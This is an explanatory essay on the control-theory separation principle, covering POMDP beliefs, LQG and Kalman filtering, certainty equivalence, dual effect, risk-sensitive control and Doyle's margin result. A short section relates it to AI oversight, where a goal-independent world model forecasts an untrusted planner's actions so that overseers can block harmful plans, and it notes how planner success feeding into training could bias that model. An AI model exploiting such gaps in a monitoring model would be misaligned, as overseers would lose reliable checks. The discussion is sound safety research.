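# When an AI's knowledge can be separated from its planner

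## What it means to separate knowledge from planning

A system that acts under uncertainty must work out what situation it is in and choose what to do about it. In control theory, the estimator does the first and the controller does the second. The separation principle is the result that, under certain conditions, engineers can design the two independently and the combined system will work as well as if they had designed both together. Outside these narrow conditions, the controller's goal affects which facts are worth finding out, and its actions affect which facts it can find out.

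Many AI systems also contain a part that predicts and a part that chooses, sometimes as separate programs and sometimes combined in one neural network. Several proposals for making such systems safe need the predicting part to be trustworthy on its own, whatever goal the choosing part later pursues. How far that is possible depends on how much of the separation principle holds outside the setting in which control theorists proved it.

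### A navigator and a captain

On a ship without satellite positioning, a navigator works out where the ship is and a captain sets the course. The *state* is the set of facts that matter for what happens next: position, heading, speed, the current, and the depth of water ahead. Nobody aboard sees the state directly. They have *observations*, such as a compass bearing on a lighthouse or a depth sounding, and each is slightly inaccurate. The navigator uses all the observations and past helm orders to form a *belief*, which here means a probability distribution over states. For example, the belief might assign a 70% probability to the ship being west of a shoal and 30% to its already being east of it.

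To update the belief as time passes, the navigator needs a *world model*. This consists of charts, tide tables and knowledge of how the ship responds to the helm, which together predict what will happen, including the result of each order the captain might give. The captain is the *planner*, the part that chooses actions to score well on a goal. The *cost function* is the number the captain tries to keep low, such as the hours of delay plus a very large penalty for running aground. Machine learning researchers usually use a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed.

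### Planning from a belief

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out this division of labour for AI researchers. Their framework, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), consists of a list of states, a list of actions, a list of possible observations and three functions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of then observing $o$. $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The agent splits into a state estimator, which maintains the belief $b$, and a policy, which maps the belief to an action. After each action and observation the estimator applies Bayes' rule:

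$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum uses the old probabilities to calculate how likely each state is after the action. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their small example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot that tries to move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west, and it stays put if there is no square in that direction. It starts out equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. Suppose it tries to move east and does not see the goal. The movement alone would give the four squares probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second try, again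 without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot has seen only identical squares, but it can now be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end.

The reward $R$ does not appear in the formula, so a robot that seeks the goal and one that avoids it should hold the same belief after the same moves and observations.

What remains is to explain why the planner can discard the full record of the voyage and keep only the belief. The argument runs backwards from the end. At the last step, the expected cost of an action is the sum, over states, of the probability of each state times the cost of the action there, so the past matters only through the belief. Call the lowest achievable value $V_1(b)$. One step earlier, the expected cost of an action $a$ is

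$$\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\,V_1(b'),$$

where $c$ is the cost and $b'$ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from $b$, $a$ and $o$. Everything in that expression depends on the past through $b$ alone. The same step repeats all the way back to the start. Two ships with different logbooks but the same belief (and the same time left) therefore have the same best course.

The argument requires a condition on the *information pattern*, control theorists' term for which decision-maker has which observations and past actions, and when. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, a paper written in 2002, states the condition as a single controller that receives every measurement and forgets nothing. The noise in each measurement must also not depend on the distant past. Such a controller's action is a function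 of its record, so the choice adds no information about the state beyond what the record already contains. In contrast, an onlooker ashore who sees the ship turn can infer something about the soundings that led the captain to turn it. Two controllers with separate instruments are each partly in the onlooker's position, so the simple argument does not hold for them.

Kreidl points out that, under these conditions, the correct way to update the belief depends on neither the cost function nor the control strategy. A system can therefore learn to update its beliefs without knowing what goal the planner will pursue.

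This weak form of separation does little to simplify planning. The planner needs an action for every belief the system might hold, and each belief is a probability distribution. The planner also needs the world model to compute $\Pr(o \mid b,a)$, the probability that the system will observe $o$ if it takes action $a$ when its belief is $b$.

### The belief still depends on the plan

The belief still depends on what the planner does. The updating rule stays fixed, but its data depend on where the ship sails. Roy and Thrun, in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, took their idea from this dependence. Ships without satellite positioning often stayed near the coast because sailors could fix their position there, even when open water offered a shorter route.

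Roy and Thrun's robot, Minerva, worked for two weeks in 1998 as a tour guide in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History. The middle of the floor was so open that a range finder could detect nothing to steer by. A conventional planner sent the robot straight across. Roy and Thrun's planner treated the robot's uncertainty about its position as an extra coordinate of the state and rewarded reaching the goal with low uncertainty, so the robot first went towards an obstacle, worked out where it was, and then went to the goal. It arrived with less uncertainty than under the conventional planner at every sensor range they compared, and the advantage was largest when the sensor was worst. To make the planning tractable, they had to assume that the robot's belief about its position was always a single bell curve, which they admit is often false for moving robots.

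The two planners could share one rule for updating position, but they ended up with different beliefs because they had different goals. Kaelbling and colleagues treat this as the normal case. In their account, every action in general both changes the world and yields information, and a POMDP does not distinguish between actions taken to change the world and actions taken to gain information.

Two stronger properties are easy to confuse with planning on beliefs. The first is *certainty equivalence*, which holds when the best action comes from treating the best guess as if it were the truth. Suppose a navigator estimates that a ship in mid-ocean is ten miles north of its track, give or take five. The captain steers to correct ten miles and can ignore the margin of error, but near a reef the captain would have to account for it. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an office robot that is almost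 sure it is on either the fourth floor or the seventh. Planning from the average of those positions would be worse than useless, because the average lies between floors.

The other is the absence of a *dual effect*. An action has a dual effect if it changes both the state and how accurately the system will know the state later. A navigator's detour has no dual effect when satellite positioning is equally good everywhere, but it does when there is a lighthouse on one side and open sea on the other, because the route then affects how well the navigator can fix the position. *Probing* means exploiting a dual effect by acting partly in order to learn.

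A system can have no dual effect and still lack certainty equivalence. For example, a ship whose satellite fixes are equally accurate everywhere has no dual effect, but it lacks certainty equivalence because it still needs a safety margin around a reef. For linear systems with quadratic costs, a 1974 theorem stated that certainty equivalence holds exactly when there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in half of the proof and a counterexample to that half of the theorem. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, write that the field still lacks a transparent account of when certainty equivalence is optimal.

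Kreidl applies the word "separation" to any controller that can work from the full belief. Derpich and Yüksel use it much more strictly, only for problems in which the controller needs just the mean of the belief.

### Where the idea came from

Economists were the first to separate knowledge from planning. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 established certainty equivalence for problems with linear laws of motion and quadratic objectives. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a chapter of an online course, presents their result as the justification for a two-step method, which Hansen and Sargent describe in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*. The planner first optimizes as if the future were certain, then substitutes the best forecasts for the unknown future values. Theil's result covered only the first action of a plan, but a planner who can revise the plan tomorrow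 only has to commit to that action today.

In engineering, *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) traces the concept to a 1961 paper by Joseph and Tou and a 1964 MIT report by Potter titled "A guidance-navigation separation theorem". Wonham proved the theorem in 1968 for a wide class of nonlinear controllers, but his proof required many technical assumptions. Georgiou and Lindquist also found that early authors commonly assumed, without checking, that the size of the estimation error does not depend on the control. That independence is central to separation and needs a proof. Planning on full beliefs developed over the same period, and Mahajan's *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* credits the idea to Stratonovich (1960) and Åström (1965).

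The connection to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is more recent. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to that effort because much alignment research consists of observations about particular models and is hard to generalise. In one illustration, which is presented as a toy example, Perrier treats the weights of a network in training as the state of a linear system with Gaussian noise, the setting in which separation works best. Control theory gives exact conditions for separation, but researchers still have to check whether a given AI system meets them.

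### The hope and the suspicion

The hope for alignment is that developers could build a world model and check it once, without reference to any goal, then use it with many planners. They could also use the model to check untrusted planners. Before a planner acted, the model would forecast the consequences of its plan, and an overseer would block the plan if those consequences were bad. When something went wrong, developers could ask whether the forecast was false or the goal was bad, since the two faults call for different repairs. Two current safety proposals, Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI, depend on versions of this idea.

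The mathematics of beliefs supports the hope that knowledge can be separated from planning, since Bayes' rule has no term for a goal. But Kaelbling and colleagues start from a complete and correct model of how the world behaves, with every state explicitly listed. No one has such a model of anything as large as an economy or the internet. Developers have to learn a model from limited data with limited computing power, and the opposing suspicion is that goals influence the model at this stage by determining what it learns.

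A chart that gives depths to the nearest metre is adequate for a ferry but dangerous for a tanker with half a metre of water under its keel, even if every sounding is correct to the stated precision. Whoever chose that precision had a kind of ship in mind. The chart will also be most detailed along the routes that ships already use.

Someone who hopes to separate knowledge from planning can answer that a model need not be perfect for every purpose. If its job is to catch a few kinds of disaster, developers can decide in advance to be precise about those. That is a fair answer, but it concedes part of the point, because the model is now built around a goal (avoiding those disasters), and its owners can vouch for it only for that purpose. The disagreement is then about how wide a range of planners can use one model before its omissions matter, which varies greatly between systems.

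### Four questions

Four questions settle most of what one would want to know about a particular system.

1. Can the knowledge be built without knowing the goal? For a POMDP with a correct model the answer is yes. For a learned model it depends on what the training rewards, and on who chose the level of detail.

2. Do the planner's actions change what is known? Minerva's did. A yes here does not make the knowledge false, but it leaves the system well informed about the places its planner had reason to visit and ignorant of the rest.

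3. Does the planner's success feed back into training the knowledge? Imagine a shipping line that promotes navigators when voyages go well, whether or not their positions were accurate. Over the years it may well end up with navigators whose reports lead captains to do profitable things. Often those will be the accurate reports. Where they are not, the line has no way to tell. This differs from the effect of the planner's route, which changes the evidence and leaves the standard of accuracy alone.

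4. How badly does the plan fail if the knowledge is slightly wrong? Small errors do not stay small automatically, because a planner searches for whatever looks best according to its model. If a chart omits one reef, the shortest route on that chart may well run straight over it, and the more routes the captain compares, the likelier it is that one of them exploits the gap. Linear-quadratic problems are kinder than most. Hansen and Sargent found that a decision-maker who fears that the model is wrong can leave the optimizing step alone and change only the forecasts. Even so, the forecasts that such a planner acts on are no longer the ones it would use if it trusted its model.

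## The linear regulator, where separation is exact

Separation loses nothing in one standard control problem, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. An engineer can build the best possible estimator without knowing the goal, and the best possible controller without knowing how noisy the sensors are. The problem is named after its three assumptions. The next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, plus noise. The penalty for deviations is quadratic, so doubling a deviation quadruples the penalty. The noise is Gaussian, meaning it follows a bell curve.

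In symbols, with state $x_t$, action $u_t$ and sensor reading $y_t$ at time $t$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + v_t$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the system, and the designer has all three. Process noise $w_t$ disturbs the state and sensor noise $v_t$ disturbs the reading. Each noise term has mean zero and is independent of the others. The controller may use every reading so far, and it minimises the expected value of

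$$\sum_t \left( x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t \right),$$

where $Q$ sets the price of being away from the target (which is zero) and $R$ sets the price of effort.

The optimal design has two parts. A *Kalman filter* uses the readings and past actions to compute the estimate $\hat{x}_t$, the mean of the belief. A *regulator* then applies $u_t = -K\hat{x}_t$, using the same matrix $K$ that would be best if the sensors showed the state perfectly. Designing the filter requires $A$, $B$, $C$ and the noise variances, while designing the regulator requires $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$. *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2018) quotes the 1960 passage in which Rudolf Kalman proposed the two stages.

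### The action cancels from the error

A system whose state is a single number is enough to see why this works. Let

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t,$$

with both noise variances equal to 1 and cost $x^2 + r u^2$ at each step. The filter first predicts the next state by adding the action to its estimate. It then corrects the prediction by a fraction $L$ of the gap between the new reading and the prediction:

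$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \hat{x}_t + u_t + L\,(y_{t+1} - \hat{x}_t - u_t)$$

Write $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ for the estimation error. Subtracting the filter's equation from the system's gives

$$e_{t+1} = (1-L)(e_t + w_t) - L\,v_{t+1}.$$

The action appears in both the true next state and the prediction, so it cancels out of the error. The new error depends only on the old error and the noise, so no choice of actions can change it.

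Suppose the true state is 2.5 and the estimate is 2. One controller pushes by −1.236, and another, which penalizes effort more, pushes by −1. Both systems have the same noise, 0.2 on the state and 0.3 on the sensor, and the same filter gain, $L = 0.618$. The first system moves to 1.464 and its estimate to 1.382. The second moves to 1.7 and its estimate to 1.618. Although the states differ, the estimation error is 0.082 in both systems.

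Since the actions do not affect the error, the designer can compute its variance before the system runs. Let $V$ be the sensor-noise variance, $\Sigma$ the error variance just after a reading and $M = \Sigma + 1$ the variance just before the next one. The best correction weight is $L = M/(M+V)$, which leaves $\Sigma = MV/(M+V)$. Repeating these two steps brings $M$ to the value that satisfies $M^2 = M + V$. For $V = 1$, that gives $M = 1.618$ and $L = 0.618$. For $V = 2$, it gives $M = 2$ and $L = 0.5$, because readings from a noisier sensor get less weight. The calculation does not use the effort penalty $r$.

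### The controller needs only the estimate

The other half of the proof shows that the controller can use the estimate as though it were the state. Let $P$ be the expected future cost per unit of squared state at the next step. The action then matters through $r u^2 + P(x+u)^2$, and completing the square turns this into

$$(r+P)(u + Kx)^2 + \frac{rP}{r+P}\,x^2, \qquad K = \frac{P}{r+P}.$$

The second term does not contain $u$. Adding the present step's $x^2$ to it gives $P$ one step earlier, so the designer can compute $P$ backwards from the last step. Far from the end, $P$ settles at the value that satisfies $P^2 = P + r$.

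Over the whole run, the expected cost is therefore a part that no action can change, plus the sum over time of $(r+P)\,E(u_t + Kx_t)^2$. The controller does not have $x_t$. It has $\hat{x}_t$, which differs from $x_t$ by the error $e_t$. Because $\hat{x}_t$ is the mean of the belief, the error averages zero given everything the controller has received, the cross term vanishes, and

$$E(u_t + Kx_t)^2 = E(u_t + K\hat{x}_t)^2 + K^2\Sigma.$$

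Setting $u_t = -K\hat{x}_t$ makes the first term zero. The controller cannot change the second term, because $\Sigma$ does not depend on the actions. In systems where actions can improve later estimates, $\Sigma$ does depend on them, and the controller might do better by accepting some extra cost now to make $\Sigma$ smaller later.

The long-run results for the example are these:

| Effort price $r$ | Sensor-noise variance $V$ | Control gain $K$ | Filter gain $L$ | Error variance $\Sigma$ | Average cost per step |
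|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 2.236 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 2.618 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.618 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.618 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Doubling the penalty on effort changes only the control gain, and doubling the sensor noise changes only the filter gain. The gains coincide numerically because $M^2 = M + V$ and $P^2 = P + r$ are the same equation. The average cost is $P + \Sigma$, where $P$ is the average cost with perfect sensors and $\Sigma$ is the added cost of not knowing the state exactly.

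In a larger system, the loss from not knowing the state exactly depends on the goal, since some errors do more harm than others. But the best filter still doesn't depend on the goal, because the Kalman filter minimises the error variance of every weighted combination of the state variables at once.

The standard separation theorem implicitly assumes an estimator that can track the system's full state. Engineers sometimes restrict a controller to fewer internal variables than the system has, because the full version would take too much computation to run. The designer must then decide which combinations of state variables to track well and which to neglect, and the right decision depends on the cost. This reduced-order problem therefore does not separate, even though its dynamics are linear, its cost is quadratic and its noise is Gaussian.

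### Noise that is not Gaussian

Baltieri and Buckley list five conditions for separating estimation from control: linear dynamics and observations, Gaussian noise, known noise variances, a quadratic cost, and an estimator that has access to all the inputs. They present the list as both necessary and sufficient, but estimation and control can be separated without Gaussian noise, contrary to a common belief. Gaussian noise makes the best estimator linear. With other noise, the designer needs a different estimator but can keep the same regulator.

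Take a state that is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and a sensor that adds Gaussian noise of variance 1. After a reading $y$, Bayes' rule makes +1 more likely than −1 by a factor of $e^{2y}$, so the mean of the belief is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{e^{2y} - 1}{e^{2y} + 1} = \tanh y.$$

The best linear estimate would be $y/2$. For a reading of 3, it gives 1.5, which is larger than the state can ever be, while $\tanh 3$ is 0.995.

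Now let the controller apply one push $u$, at cost $(x+u)^2 + ru^2$. For any belief, the expected value of $(x+u)^2$ is $(\hat{x}+u)^2$ plus the variance of the belief. The variance does not depend on $u$, so the best push is $-\hat{x}/(1+r)$, which here is $-\tanh(y)/(1+r)$. A controller with perfect sensors would use the same factor $1/(1+r)$. The variance here is $1 - \tanh^2 y$, so an extreme reading leaves less uncertainty than a middling one. That never happens with Gaussian noise, but separation still holds because the action does not affect the variance.

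"Treat the best guess as the truth" is an imprecise instruction. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) point out that the guess can depend on how the problem is written down. Suppose an unknown quantity is 1 or 9 with equal probability. Its mean is 5. But its square root is 1 or 3, with mean 2, so someone who described the quantity by its square root would guess that it is 4.

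Their definition avoids this by averaging actions. The certainty-equivalent action is the average, over the belief, of what a controller would do if it knew every disturbance, past and future. In the LQG problem, that controller's action is a linear function of the state and the coming disturbances, so averaging replaces the state with $\hat{x}$ and the disturbances with zero. This gives $-K\hat{x}$ again, which van de Water and Willems prove is the optimal control.

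### What the early proofs missed

The cancellation argument has a gap that does not matter in discrete time but matters a good deal in continuous time. The argument splits the state into the part that would have occurred with no control and the part that the actions caused. The controller has a record of its actions, so the second part is known and cancels from the error. But the controller estimates the first part from readings taken while the control is running, and a nonlinear control law might, in principle, make those readings more informative.

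In discrete time this cannot happen. Today's action affects only later readings, so the estimator can subtract the effect of each action in turn and recover exactly the readings that an uncontrolled system would have produced. Georgiou and Lindquist show that any fixed delay between reading and action also prevents this in continuous time. Without a delay, the argument does not apply because the subtraction has no first step.

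Several textbooks avoided the difficulty by taking the discrete-time result and letting the time step go to zero. Georgiou and Lindquist object that this is circular, because it assumes that the control leaves the information unchanged. In a popular textbook, Kwakernaak and Sivan proved the theorem for linear control laws, then stated that it held for all control laws "without qualification".

van de Water and Willems give an example of what a careless definition lets in. A controller would do very well if its action matched a hidden random signal, but its only sensor displays its own action. Suppose that the rules require only that the action be a function of the readings. Then "set the action equal to the hidden signal" is allowed: once the controller does it, the sensor displays the signal, and the action is indeed a function of the reading. The sensible answer is to do nothing.

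Georgiou and Lindquist close the gap by considering only feedback loops that an engineer could build. For every possible course of the noise, the loop's equations must have exactly one solution, and that solution must not depend on the future. They show that this rules out some loops even when each component could be built. For example, if a loop feeds a signal back into itself together with a delayed copy, the only solution to its equations is a machine that outputs the future of its own input, with the sign reversed.

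They prove that the controlled and uncontrolled readings carry the same information in every loop that passes the test. The separation theorem follows, and it covers nonlinear control laws as well as linear ones. They then extend it from Gaussian noise to any *martingale*, a process whose expected future change is always zero, including martingales that jump. The designer keeps the matrix $K$ and replaces the Kalman filter with whatever computes the mean of the belief.

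The extension requires checking that the resulting loop is well-behaved in their sense. In their example, the state jumps by +1 or −1 at a random moment, and the controller has to bring it back to zero using a noisy sensor. They derive an explicit nonlinear filter but could not show that the loop meets the condition, so the design's optimality remained a conjecture.

### When the mean is not enough

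The controller can discard everything about the belief except its mean because the cost is quadratic. In the earlier example, where the state is +1 or −1, a sensor reading of exactly 0 gives a belief with mean 0, between the two possible values, like the office robot's average floor. Under a quadratic cost, doing nothing is best. If the cost is instead 1 whenever the state ends up more than half a unit from zero, and 0 otherwise, doing nothing always fails and a full push in either direction succeeds half the time, so the controller needs to know that the belief has two peaks.

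With linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, part of the separation still holds under other costs. The belief is always a bell curve whose width the designer can compute in advance, so a controller can still run on the estimate alone. Wonham proved his theorem for more general costs in this form. But the designer has to build the control rule for that particular width, and the rule has to change if the sensor gets worse. The first line of the argument above (same filter whatever the goal) therefore still holds, but the second (same $K$ whatever the sensors) does not.

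Hard limits on the state have a similar effect, because the controller has to allow for the margin of error around its estimate, as the captain does near a reef.

*Intrinsic Separation Principles* (Houska, 2023) addresses linear systems with limits of this kind, to which the usual theorem does not apply. Its controller acts on the whole set of states that remain possible and computes no estimate. A kind of separation still holds, because an action moves this set without changing its size or shape. The designer can therefore predict how much will be known about the state before choosing a control law. Planning is harder than in the LQG problem, but the goal still has no effect on the knowledge.

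These results do not carry over to two controllers with different information, even if everything is linear, quadratic and Gaussian.

### The estimator needs a record of the actions

The fifth condition on Baltieri and Buckley's list is that the filter must receive a copy of each command $u_t$, which it adds to its estimate at every step. This condition is easy to overlook because engineers can usually satisfy it with a wire. Neuroscientists call the corresponding signal in animals an efference copy, and they disagree about what it contains. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019) states the requirement more broadly, saying that the estimator must receive all the forces acting on the agent, including external ones.

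Without the copy, the error equation for the scalar example becomes

$$e_{t+1} = (1-L)(e_t + u_t + w_t) - L\,v_{t+1},$$

and the action is back. In the numerical case above, the two errors were both 0.082. For a filter that leaves out the actions, they are −0.39 for the controller with cheap effort and −0.30 for the other. In the long run the error variance rises from 0.618 to 0.755 with $r = 1$, but to 0.726 with $r = 2$. The accuracy of the knowledge now depends on the goal. An estimator equipped with the controller's rule could work out the actions for itself, but then its design would depend on the controller, which is what separation was meant to avoid.

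Baltieri and Buckley argue that the first four conditions can hold approximately, whereas a copy of the commands is either present or absent. They warn that without a copy, estimates soon become imprecise and control becomes unstable. The effect is milder in the scalar example, where the loop stays stable and the average cost rises from 2.24 to 2.37. The all-or-nothing claim also seems too strong. If the copy has a small random error unrelated to the command, the designer can count that error as extra process noise, and the theorem still holds. An error that grows with the action does break separation.

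Baltieri and Buckley are themselves interested in brains. They favour *active inference*, a theory in which an animal predicts its own bodily sensations, and its reflexes then move its body to fit the predictions. The theory doesn't use the copy, and they accept that perception and action are therefore no longer separate modules.

### A cost that shifts the estimate

So far, changing the goal has at worst forced the controller to use more of the belief. A *risk-sensitive* cost has a larger effect. Let $G$ be the total quadratic cost of a run. The controller now minimises the expected value of $\exp(\theta G/2)$ instead of that of $G$. When the risk parameter $\theta$ is positive, the exponential gives rare, very high-cost runs much more weight.

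*Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria* (Jacobson, 1973) solved problems of this type. Jacobson found that the best controller is still linear but depends on the variance of the process noise, so certainty equivalence fails. He also showed that the same controller solves a game without randomness. *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise* (Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson, 1974) added noisy sensors. *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (Whittle, 1981) then showed that modified versions of certainty equivalence and the separation theorem still hold.

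Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, explains Whittle's method as a contest. The controller picks the action that minimises the cost, while an imaginary opponent picks the unknown quantities that maximise it. The opponent pays a penalty for picking implausible values. Suppose the belief about the state has mean 1 and variance 0.5, the risk parameter is 1, and the controller has a single push to make. The two sides contend over

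$$(x+u)^2 + r u^2 - \frac{(x-1)^2}{0.5}.$$

For a given push $u$, the opponent's best choice is $x = 2 + u$. For a given $x$, the controller's best push is $u = -x/(1+r)$. Both conditions hold at $x = 1.33$ and $u = -0.67$ when $r = 1$, and at $x = 1.5$ and $u = -0.5$ when $r = 2$. An ordinary controller would take $x$ to be 1 in both cases and push by −0.5 and −0.33. Averaging the exponential over the bell curve confirms the result without an opponent. The controller then minimises $2(1+u)^2 + ru^2$, which gives the same pushes.

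The planner therefore acts as if the state were 1.33 or 1.5, depending on the penalty on effort, even though the evidence is the same. When effort is heavily penalized, the controller corrects less of the deviation. This leaves it more exposed to the bad cases, so it guards against them more. If effort were not penalized, the shift would disappear. At this level of uncertainty, a risk parameter of 2 or more makes the expected cost infinite for every action, so the problem has no solution.

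Vitale applies the method to a central bank. Under the ordinary quadratic cost, a bank that cares only about inflation sets interest rates so that its inflation forecast equals the target. A risk-averse bank may expect inflation to deviate from the target, and it reacts more aggressively to economic data.

In the single-push example, the knowledge can still be kept separate from the planner, because the belief (mean 1, variance 0.5) does not depend on the goal and the pessimism can stay inside the planner. This is harder when penalties build up over time. Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983), in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*, solved the general case and found a filter that has the same structure as Kalman's but includes the penalty. The equation for the filter's variance subtracts the risk parameter times the penalty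 weight on deviations from the sensor's precision (one divided by its noise variance). If the sensor-noise variance and the penalty weight are both 1 and the risk parameter is 0.5, the filter's variance evolves as if the sensor's noise variance were doubled. Another term pushes the estimate away from the target.

The reason is that the exponential makes past costs multiply future ones. Ordinary costs add, so the cost so far doesn't affect what the controller should do next. Because the controller cannot see the state, it doesn't know the cost so far exactly, and its uncertainty about that cost is linked to its uncertainty about the present state. A belief about the present state alone leaves this out. Consistent with this explanation, Bensoussan and van Schuppen's filter reduces to the ordinary Kalman filter when deviations add to the cost only at the end.

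Bensoussan and van Schuppen conclude that the separation property does not hold in general, because the part of the calculation that resembles a filter no longer computes the mean of the belief. Whittle speaks of a modified separation theorem, because the calculation still splits into two parts. They agree on the mathematics. Bensoussan and van Schuppen's point is the one that matters to anyone who wants knowledge that a second planner could reuse, because a number inside a risk-sensitive controller may look like an estimate of the state but also depend on the goal.

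### No guaranteed margin

The risk-averse planner has the same mathematics as Hansen and Sargent's planner, which allows for errors in its model. An ordinary LQG controller makes no such allowance, so it could do badly when its model is wrong. In the proof of separation, the action cancels from the estimation error only if the filter models the action's effect correctly. If the true effect of a push is $m$ times what the filter assumes, a term $(m-1)u_t$ stays in the error, and the controller's actions disturb the estimates it relies on.

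Engineers measure tolerance for this kind of mistake by the *gain margin*, the factor by which the true effect can differ from the assumed one before the system becomes unstable. When the sensors show the whole state, the regulator is guaranteed to stay stable if the true effect is at least half the assumed one, with no upper limit. In the 1970s it was an open question whether any such guarantee held when a Kalman filter estimated the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that none did.

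Doyle proved it with a single counterexample, a system with two state variables, one input and one sensor, which is unstable if left alone. Let $q$ be the price of deviations and $\sigma$ the variance of the process noise. The size of the control gain is then $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and that of the filter gain is $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. For the combined system to be stable, it is necessary that

$$1 + (1-m)\,f d > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}.$$

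Raising $q$ and $\sigma$ can make $fd$ arbitrarily large and the margin arbitrarily small, while each half of the design remains optimal.

The margin is thin even at moderate values. With $q = \sigma = 1$, the limit on $m$ is 1.06, so an actuator 6% stronger than modeled makes the system unstable. *doyle counterexample*, a set of notes on the problem, gives a lower limit of 0.92 and shows that the upper margin shrinks to about two parts in ten million when $\sigma = 10^{12}$. In the same example, the regulator that observes the full state has no upper limit, and neither does a simple PID controller, the standard controller in industry.

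Not every LQG design is fragile, despite Doyle's result. The scalar example with $r = 1$ and $V = 1$ stays stable until the true effect of a push is six times the assumed one. But engineers cannot tell from the theory which designs are fragile, and Doyle concluded that they have to test the margins of each design separately. The problem also affects systems that are stable by themselves, and Doyle notes that such counterexamples are easy to construct.

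Doyle suggested giving up some of the filter's accuracy as a remedy, by designing it for noise that the real system does not have. This kind of adjustment works in the notes' second LQG design, where raising the assumed noise variance from 1 to $10^{12}$ widens the upper gain margin from 1.08 to 167. The designer has made the filter worse at estimating the state under the actual noise for the sake of the controller.

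## Systems where acting changes what can be known

The separation theorem for the linear regulator assumes that the designer knows how strongly each push moves the system. A controller that has to learn this while running can do so only by pushing, and a push that reveals a lot may be very bad for its goal. A sensor that works better in some places than in others creates a similar conflict. In both cases actions have a dual effect, changing both the system's state and how accurately the controller can know it, which never happens in the linear regulator.

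### An actuator of unknown strength

Suppose a controller chooses an input $u$ and then observes the output

$$y = \theta u + e,$$

where $e$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 and $\theta$ is the unknown strength of the actuator, such as the thrust a boat's engine gives per unit of throttle. The belief about $\theta$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $P$.

Dividing the output by $u$ gives $\theta + e/u$, which is a reading of $\theta$ with noise variance $1/u^2$. Precisions (one divided by the variance) add up when Gaussian evidence is combined with a Gaussian belief, so the new precision is $1/P + u^2$. The belief therefore changes to

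$$P' = \frac{P}{1+Pu^2}, \qquad m' = m + \frac{Pu}{1+Pu^2}\,(y - um).$$

The larger the input, the more the variance falls. An input of zero leaves it unchanged, because the output is then nothing but noise.

These formulas do not include the controller's goal. With $m = 0.2$ and $P = 1$, if an input of 5 produces an output of 3, the new mean is 0.58, regardless of why the controller chose that input. But the goal determines which inputs the controller tries. A controller with a target output of 0 sets $u = 0$, and its variance is still 1 after a thousand steps. Its belief is not false, but a second planner with a target output of 1 would gain nothing by inheriting it.

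Now let the target be 1. Leaving out the noise, which no controller can avoid, the expected squared error is

$$E(\theta u - 1)^2 = (mu-1)^2 + Pu^2.$$

A certainty-equivalent controller treats 0.2 as the true strength and chooses $u = 1/0.2 = 5$. This makes the first term zero, but the second is 25. If the true strength is 1.2, one standard deviation above the estimate, the output will be 6. However, this choice of $u$ also reduces the variance of the strength estimate from 1 to 0.04.

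A *cautious* controller minimises the whole expression, which gives $u = m/(m^2+P) = 0.19$. Its expected squared error is 0.96, barely below the 1 it would get by doing nothing. The variance also ends at 0.96, so the controller has learned almost nothing.

### How caution turns a controller off

The cautious controller uses small inputs because it is uncertain, and those inputs leave it uncertain. This gets worse if the actuator's strength drifts. If drift adds 0.05 to the variance at every step, the cautious input reduces the variance from 1 to 0.96, but drift then raises it to 1.01, so the controller is less certain than when it started. If the estimate stays near 0.2, the next input will be even smaller.

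In *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, Åström (1975) reports that the control signal can stay at zero for long periods. Control theorists call this "turn-off", a term used at least as early as Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). The certainty-equivalent controller instead uses enormous inputs when its estimate of the actuator's strength is close to zero. Åström found both controllers useful when the unknown parameters were constant, but they had trouble when the actuator's strength could change sign, because the estimate then has to pass through zero.

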